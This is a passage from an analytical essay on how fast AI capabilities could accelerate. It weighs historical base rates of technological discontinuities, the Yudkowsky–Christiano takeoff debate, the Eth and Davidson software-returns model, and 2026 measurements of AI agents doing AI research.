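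"Very rarely" is also an impression rather than a measurement. AI Impacts collected its trends to look for jumps and never counted feedback loops. To get a base rate, someone would have to list a representative set of loops and decide what counts as dominating the world. The list would include some loops that did come to dominate, such as the growth of human knowledge, which makes more knowledge easier to acquire. AI Impacts' reply therefore depends on historical evidence that the group did not collect.

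### Hanson's four transitions

Hanson's objection was partly about method. In 2008 posts that Yudkowsky quotes, he warned that people who want to ignore the outside view can always explain why their case is exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom. He also distrusted theoretical concepts invented for the occasion. Because such concepts are easy to make up, he thought people should first check that they are useful in areas they know well. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. By this standard, people should use the idea of a "difficulty curve" to explain something about an ordinary industry before applying it to superintelligent machines.

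This argument depends on how often forecasters go wrong, not on how often technologies jump, and the planning experiments that made the outside view popular support it. Yudkowsky answered that the outside view had beaten the inside view on tasks such as this year's Christmas shopping, which is very similar to last year's. He expected it to do worse when a new case differs from past cases more than those cases differ from each other. That restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't make the inside view any more accurate on unfamiliar problems. Hanson's test is also close to Yudkowsky's own proposal to write theories down precisely enough that historical evidence could count against them.

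Hanson did offer a precedent, though it came from the history of growth and not from particular technologies. He saw long periods of steady growth that ended when a faster kind of growth appeared with little warning:

| Transition | Approximate start |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago |
| Humans | 2 million years ago |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago |
| Industry | 200 years ago |

From these he inferred that another transition was perhaps overdue. It would take a few years at most, and afterward the economy would double every week to every month, compared with about every fifteen years in 2013. That is 180 to 780 times as fast. Even if the economy doubled only once a month, output would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

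Here the outside view leads to a forecast that economic growth will soon become hundreds of times faster, even though people often treat that view as the cautious option. The forecast is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare, because Hanson expected a change in the growth rate and not a direct jump in capability.

Hanson's list also weakens the claim that nothing like AI has happened before, since two of the four transitions involved new kinds of brains. These two are only partial precedents, though, because natural selection improved the brains and set the pace, and no animal redesigned itself. The transitions show that better minds can lead to faster growth, but not what happens when those minds produce even better ones.

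Four cases is also a very small sample. Yudkowsky thought that nobody should be able to use evidence like this to derive a doubling time between a month and a year, the range in Hanson's earlier work. He admitted that this came close to arguing that nobody else could know because he didn't. The 2008 post gave a week to a month, so the two ranges together run from a week to a year, about a fiftyfold difference in speed.

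Yudkowsky had a more specific complaint about Hanson's model of an economy run by software brains, none of them smarter than a human. He guessed that adding more minds brings the smallest returns, that larger or faster minds bring more, and that better-designed minds bring the most. He argued that ten chimpanzees can't replace one human, so the number of minds can't be what matters most. A forecast that leaves out the other improvements would then be too low. Hanson replied that a model has to leave out important factors, and that he didn't consider these effects negligible. If his model does leave them out, its growth rates exclude the effect in dispute, and we can't use historical data to correct them.

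### The weaker AI comes first

By the 2010s machine learning had advanced much further than brain uploading, which made Hanson's scenario look less likely. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano then took over as the main defender of gradual progress, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly less intelligent one, which will already transform the world. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it, so progress should start to accelerate while AI still contributes only a little. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, by Alexander, presents a later version of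 the idea. In it, coding tools such as Codex speed up AI research slightly, and nearly human-level AIs later do the vast majority of the work and speed it up many times.

Christiano's argument could be correct even if recursive feedback had no precedent, because it concerns the order in which systems appear. That order doesn't determine how much time passes between them. Suppose AI adds 1 percent to the work of human researchers, and its contribution doubles every year. It would add 8 percent after three years and 64 percent after six, and match the humans about eight months later, so people would have years to notice. If the contribution doubled every month, AI would pass through the same stages in less than seven months.

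Yudkowsky attacked this gap in September 2021, when he and Christiano debated the essay in a chatroom. MIRI published the debate almost unedited. Yudkowsky agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but thought it might come only a month or an hour before a great one. He pointed out that a nuclear reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001.

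The numbers partly support him. Suppose an AI makes one improvement, and each improvement leads on average to k more in the next round:

| Rounds | Total improvements if k = 0.999 | Total improvements if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

A tiny difference in design eventually makes an enormous difference to the result, but only after thousands of rounds. How sudden the change would seem depends on how long each round lasts.

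The comparison also leaves out the human researchers. AI doesn't have to keep the process going by itself, because humans are already improving it. Christiano guessed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could improve itself explosively after about five person-years of engineering, if it had a vast amount of computing power and perfectly reliable hardware. That might take billions of years, and humans would improve it far sooner, so its ability to improve alone would make no practical difference. Another participant found the claim wild, arguing that a system that occasionally produces a new idea about machine learning is very far from one that can keep improving itself with increasing returns.

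Christiano thought the important moment would come when AI became as fast as humans at improving AI, not when it first became self-sustaining. He argued that one could estimate the speed of takeoff from how long AI was taking to double in usefulness around that time. His guess was about a year, not weeks. He compared this moment to the point when human culture became as fast as biological evolution and overtook it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could identify such a point in hominid history.

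Christiano's estimate needs the historical record of AI, because rates of progress in bridges or ship size can't show how quickly AI is becoming more useful to AI researchers.

His argument also assumes that people will use the weaker systems. He reasoned that if one AI could set off an explosion in a day, an AI from some years earlier could have done it in a month, so the slower explosion would have come first. But he granted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people held off using AI in AI research for some reason other than its lack of ability, and then changed their minds. Unused ability would build up in the meantime, as aircraft speed did before the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

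### Which measure should be smooth?

Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so the economy would already be growing extraordinarily fast before the fastest growth began.

Yudkowsky considered this the wrong thing to measure. He expected economic output to stay close to its trend until AI overwhelmed everything, because laws and institutions limit what people can do with better technology. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went to bureaucracy. In his view, a company might have an AI that was about to end the world while the same technology was still waiting for approval to drive cars. Christiano replied that factories, robots, solar panels and computers had a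 lot of room to grow, and he doubted that every country would forbid that growth.

If Yudkowsky was right, smooth economic growth is no evidence of a gradual takeoff. But his answer also makes his view harder to test, because he expected few unusual economic figures before the end. Christiano complained about this, and the two had trouble finding anything to bet on.

Christiano suggested several other measures, including the computing power needed to perform a fixed task and the quality of AI's work for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that any of them captured real progress in AI.

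Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether to plot progress against time or effort. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought the break was smaller and attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. He guessed that progress would look reasonable after adjusting for the extra spending, though he hadn't studied the case in detail. He argued that nobody could cause a similar jump in the most powerful AI by outspending the field, because the industry would by then already be investing hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Yudkowsky replied that extra money doesn't always help, since core research teams often stop benefiting from new members beyond about fifty people. He added that a small group might be working on an unusual approach that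 the rest of the industry had neglected.

Christiano based this on two generalizations from history, that making a technology valuable usually takes a lot of work and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. He was a little less sure of the second. On this account, the Wright brothers had few competitors because the first airplanes were almost worthless and everyone could see that they would be. AI Impacts' results can't properly test these claims because they don't track effort or spending.

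Yudkowsky thought that even smooth technical progress often has an uneven effect on the world. An early system can contain 95 percent of the ideas in a later one but have almost none of its impact. He knew of no digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. This is also a claim about history, and a few memorable examples can't show how common such cases are. A count of technologies would help if it measured their impact as well as their performance.

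### An unknown reason for rarity

In a later conversation, Rob Bensinger of MIRI returned to essentially the barrel argument. He couldn't see what physical mechanism would make all new technologies start out with little impact. If physicists discovered a completely new kind of bomb, its power would depend on the physics, and they could learn almost nothing about it from the history of boats and buildings. He thought the abilities of the first human-level AI likewise depend on facts about computer science and human thought, not on the fact that the first steam engine didn't take over the world.

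Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered the best defense of using history anyway. Suppose that in a great many fields, new discoveries very rarely have a large and immediate impact. One could conclude either that each field is different and has nothing to teach about the others, or that some unidentified common cause makes such impact rare. Since people are ignorant of many causes, Shah didn't think it unreasonable to assume there was a common cause and expect it to apply to AI until there was evidence that it didn't.

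This argument answers the claim that a frequency is meaningless without a mechanism. If fields as different as shipbuilding and medicine show the same pattern, a shared cause is a natural explanation, and one can rely on it without knowing what it is. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden takeoff seem absurd. The argument is also open to the Lucas critique: if the unknown cause is related to how human researchers work, it might stop operating when AI takes over the research, and nobody could tell in advance.

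Shah illustrated the idea by supposing that one technology in 20 had caused some kind of dramatic jump. A person in 1800 who heard that a future bomb would destroy cities could then start with a 5 percent chance that it would also destroy the Earth. Learning that the bomb relied on entirely new physics would be a good reason to move away from 5 percent. Shah knew of no comparable news about AI, and suspected that Yudkowsky thought of general intelligence as fundamentally different from what neural networks do.

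Bensinger based his argument on humans rather than on new physics. Human brains evolved without any particle physics to practice on, yet later proved capable of it. Since general intelligence had already taken over the world once, he considered the base rate for all technologies irrelevant, just as a customer in a bookstore has no reason to worry that most stores don't sell books. But this assumes we already know that AI belongs with the human case. Shah asked whether AI would acquire general intelligence in one step or through many systems that each had a little more of it, and the example of humans doesn't settle that.

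Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are really about the history of technology rather than the technology itself. That describes the dispute over reference classes quite well, but not the exchange between Shah and Bensinger, who differed over how much weight to give history largely because they had different expectations about how AI would work.

Sempere objected that the 5 percent figure was much lower than the 24 percent from the survey of fifty technologies. Shah accepted 24 percent as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but gave four reasons for a much lower figure in this case:

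- The jump has to happen near human level, and not just at any time.
- People had worked on AI for 60 years and were putting a lot of effort into it, so they had probably found most of the easy improvements.
- Nobody could point to a likely cause, whereas physicists might have predicted the jump from nuclear weapons in advance. (Shah allowed that this could be hindsight.)
- The jump under discussion was far larger than the ones in the survey.

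Together, these four reasons lowered Shah's estimate to well below 5 percent, before allowing for the possibility that the whole approach was mistaken. The first and last reasons follow from defining the event more narrowly. The other two depend on what researchers know about AI, so new discoveries could overturn them even if the historical count stayed the same.

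## What have AI's own record and direct measurements shown since?

Two of the 38 trends that AI Impacts investigated were in AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One is the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in an image recognition contest, which Geoffrey Hinton's team won in 2012 with a neural network called AlexNet.

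### Chess and image recognition

The chess record is long, and the programs were improving quickly, by about fifty points a year according to Grace's 2013 study. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity from one year to the next would take

(10 + 1) × 50 = 550 points

Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 550 points above an opponent should score about 96 percent against them. No new champion was that far ahead of the last, so the absence of a jump in chess is a real finding.

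The image recognition record is much shorter. AI Impacts had data only from 2010 to 2012, so only two contests came before AlexNet, the fewest its rules allowed for a trend. LeCun wrote in his email that the error rate fell by about ten percentage points. That would be a ten-year discontinuity only if the rate had previously been falling by less than about 0.9 points a year.

An error rate also can't fall below zero. If it had stood at 25 percent and been falling by 2.5 points a year, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only nine years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, and still found no ten-year discontinuity. But two contests can't establish much of a trend on any scale. AlexNet may also have started a period of faster progress, which data ending in 2012 couldn't show.

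### A change of pace in 2024

Newer records cover many more abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years, and that the growth sped up in April 2024.

It compared this with a series from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

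Epoch AI has also measured the trend since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best score has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The fitted change in April 2024 came five months before that release, so either reasoning models were not the whole cause or the fitted date is imprecise.

This is a growth-rate change and not a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 about 1.2 years later. If a researcher had missed every model in between and still expected 6 points a year, the discontinuity would be

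(154.0 − 136.6) / 6 − 1.2 ≈ 1.7 years

A ten-year discontinuity on this index would take more than 60 points at once.

The ten-year threshold is also very high on METR's series. METR found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, ten years of progress would be a 145,000-fold increase. A model that suddenly went from one-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks would be less than four years ahead of the trend.

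Epoch AI has tested whether AI progress changed pace once or keeps accelerating by fitting several kinds of curve to capability data. These include a straight line with one bend, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and curves that steepen continuously, such as an exponential. The two possibilities are hard to distinguish because a bent line and a gently steepening curve can fit a few years of data about equally well, yet they lead to very different forecasts.

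The METR data can even support a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve is steepest on June 6, 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. The paper also fits a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. That model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

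Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve fitted the data with a much smaller error than METR's exponential. However, they measured the error in task length, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of task length. An error measured in task length depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10 percent error on a 200-minute horizon is 20 minutes, while a 300 percent error on a 2-minute horizon is only 6. The better fit is therefore weak evidence for a slowdown. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and they cautioned that the data alone could not rule out either one.

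### Faster than forecast

Progress can be faster than people forecast without being discontinuous. Suppose AI ability has doubled every six months for years, and a forecaster expects it to slow to one doubling a year. If the old trend continues, ability grows 16-fold in two years instead of 4-fold. The forecast is too low by a factor of four, even though there was no discontinuity.

A large jump can also be predictable. The first intercontinental missile advanced the speed of crossing the Atlantic by about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate, but someone following rockets in the 1950s could have predicted it.

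Tests scored as a percentage add another complication. If many of a test's problems are about equally hard, a fairly small gain in ability could take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Forecasts that prove too slow are still some evidence of acceleration, because acceleration is one possible cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of acceleration. The other signs were ambiguous. Revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but Todd thought this probably wasn't enough to speed up progress much.

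### Software doublings per doubling of effort

All these records plot ability against calendar time, so they have the same gap as Grace's 2013 data. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to fill it with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought. They considered a future in which AI does all AI research while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed, so progress has to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods, data and tools.

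Their main quantity is

r = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Software doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much cognitive work. If r is 2, for example, doubling all the research ever done on AI software doubles the software twice, making it four times as good.

Eth and Davidson explain the consequences with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. The model starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. Progress then accelerates, and in the model it becomes infinite after eight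 months.

In both cases improvements get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the number of AIs grows. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AIs are available to do it, so

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

This is below 1, which means that progress accelerates, whenever r is above 1.

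One can estimate r from human research, before AI takes over. In a field that grows steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent. That gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warned that its assumptions were questionable.

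They put more weight on image recognition. Epoch AI had estimated r for that field at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for one kind of machine learning and 3.5 for the logic solvers that Grace had studied.

These figures mostly describe doing the same thing with less computing power. Eth and Davidson raised them to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware in their scenario is fixed. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

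| r | Source of the value | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | low end of the final range | 2.00 | 13-fold growth in a year |
| 0.8 | chess | 1.19 | 114-fold growth in a year |
| 1 | threshold | 1.00 | 4,096-fold growth in a year |
| 1.4 | image recognition | 0.82 | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | high end of the final range | 0.71 | infinite after 3.4 months |

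The infinities come from assuming that r never changes. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall toward zero as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Progress could also be fast for a while even if r is below 1, as the first two rows show.

### Objections to the estimate

The biggest problem with the historical r is that human researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments while they were improving software, so it may overstate their contribution. Suppose that researchers and chips contribute equally and have grown at the same rate. If only the number of researchers keeps growing, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and software progress slows down instead of accelerating.

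Eth and Davidson replied that with better software, experiments need less computing power, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. Researchers could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson acknowledged that improvements might run out faster if hardware were fixed, because in the past each new scale of hardware may have brought a new set of easy discoveries.

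Training time is another possible bottleneck, since it can take months to train a new model. Eth and Davidson thought this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use some of the gains to shorten training. For example, if efficiency improves 30-fold, developers could train in a third of the time and still have a 10-fold improvement left for a larger model. This works only if training can keep getting shorter, and Ord considered it very unlikely that it could do so indefinitely.

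The formula might also be wrong. Eth and Davidson based it partly on other technologies whose costs fell by a regular percentage each time production doubled. They considered it more plausible than the main alternatives but admitted that a mistake in it could overturn the analysis.

They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" in their scenario, but that nobody could be confident either way. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2013 that early attempts to measure returns would end in "Dunno", and a range with 1 near the middle isn't much better. The estimate is still far more useful than a graph of performance over time, because it shows which number matters and what evidence could narrow it down. The calculation also doesn't require a discontinuity.

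### AI at work in a laboratory

Yudkowsky had no self-improvement loop to observe in 2013. By 2026, AI was doing part of the research at the companies that build it, though people still directed the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that its AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated the recent growth in coding-agent use from what that use would cost at list prices.

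These figures measure input, and an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish much more or much less than a person does in a day. OpenAI also reported that each researcher was running more experiments, but its computing power had grown too, so AI wasn't the only possible cause. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest, since the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

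OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which includes success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference (running a finished model for its users).

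Suppose that 46 percent applied to all research work, that AI did its share instantly, and that the rest took people as long as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9

The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments take time. It could also be larger, because cheap labor makes new kinds of research worthwhile. The success rate doesn't account for these factors or measure how much the next model improves as a result, which is needed to estimate a return on reinvestment.

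### Choosing experiments

A better AI researcher might need fewer experiments to reach the same result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. The AI under evaluation designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments, and it was the same in every run so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison.

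Each run had up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the AI needed 20, the AI had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

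The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The growth rate changed sharply, but this is still not a jump ten years ahead of the trend. Nine months at the new rate bring three doublings, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate, so the multiplier ends up less than three years ahead.

The final scores from the same runs, however, show no clear acceleration. Relative to the expert's score, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can hold because, if each further gain in score takes a multiple of the compute, an AI can become far more efficient while its final score improves only modestly. So the evidence for acceleration depends on whether one cares about the compute needed to reach a known standard or about how far past that standard AI can go.

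The multiplier is relevant to the main objection to Eth and Davidson, because AI that needs half as many hours of experiments can partly make up for a shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their newer trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better research judgment alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in frontier research as it did on their eight tasks.

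That is a large assumption, because the tasks needed only one chip and the AI could check its progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. They also note that frontier research rarely has such a clear measure of progress.

In a smaller test, they made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, while total cost rose by 53 percent. This is close to a direct measurement of the return on extra thinking, and it suggests that the return is less than proportional. But the uncertainty range for the efficiency factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have brought no benefit or may have raised efficiency by more than it raised cost. Nobody went on to use the gains to build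 a better model.

### New ideas and the choice of problems

If progress depends on new ideas, being good at familiar kinds of experiment may not be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a method's structure. None contained an invented component absent from the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The result therefore may not mean that AI can only refine human ideas, since a 40-hour test may be a poor way to look for inventions.

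TasteVal also gives the AI a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that human researchers published in the same areas. The AI agents fell well short of the human researchers, mainly because they didn't turn general directions into the approaches that people went on to pursue, and less because they missed the directions themselves.

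In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other humans and 50 percent for a coin toss.

Both tests score AI against human choices. That is reasonable while AI's judgment is clearly worse than the researchers', but an AI with better judgment would also disagree with them and lose points for it.

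### Two links in the loop

In 2018 AI Impacts had proposed measuring each part of the feedback loop separately and then calculating how fast the whole loop would run. The later studies make it possible to say more precisely what that would involve. Let a be the number of times that research output doubles when AI ability doubles, and let r be Eth and Davidson's measure of how research improves AI. Progress accelerates if

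a × r > 1

Eth and Davidson in effect set *a* at 1, because in their scenario AI does all the research and doubling the amount of AI doubles the work done. If human decisions or a shortage of chips limited *a* to 0.5, *r* would have to be above 2. If better models also made everyone's experiments more productive, *a* could be above 1, and a lower *r* would be enough.

OpenAI's figures and TasteVal are evidence about a, while the estimates of r come from decades of human research. One can't simply multiply the two, because a doubling on one study's scale need not equal a doubling on another's. OpenAI counted agent hours and completed tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn measured hours saved on a single chip, and Eth and Davidson mostly used the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. The studies also cover different periods, and r may have changed since researchers estimated it.

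To measure the return itself, someone would have to follow several generations of AI at one laboratory and record how much work people and AI put into each generation, how many chips they used, and how much better it was at AI research than its predecessor. The laboratories are in the best position to collect these figures. Eth and Davidson recommended that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies should have to track their progress toward self-improving AI in public.
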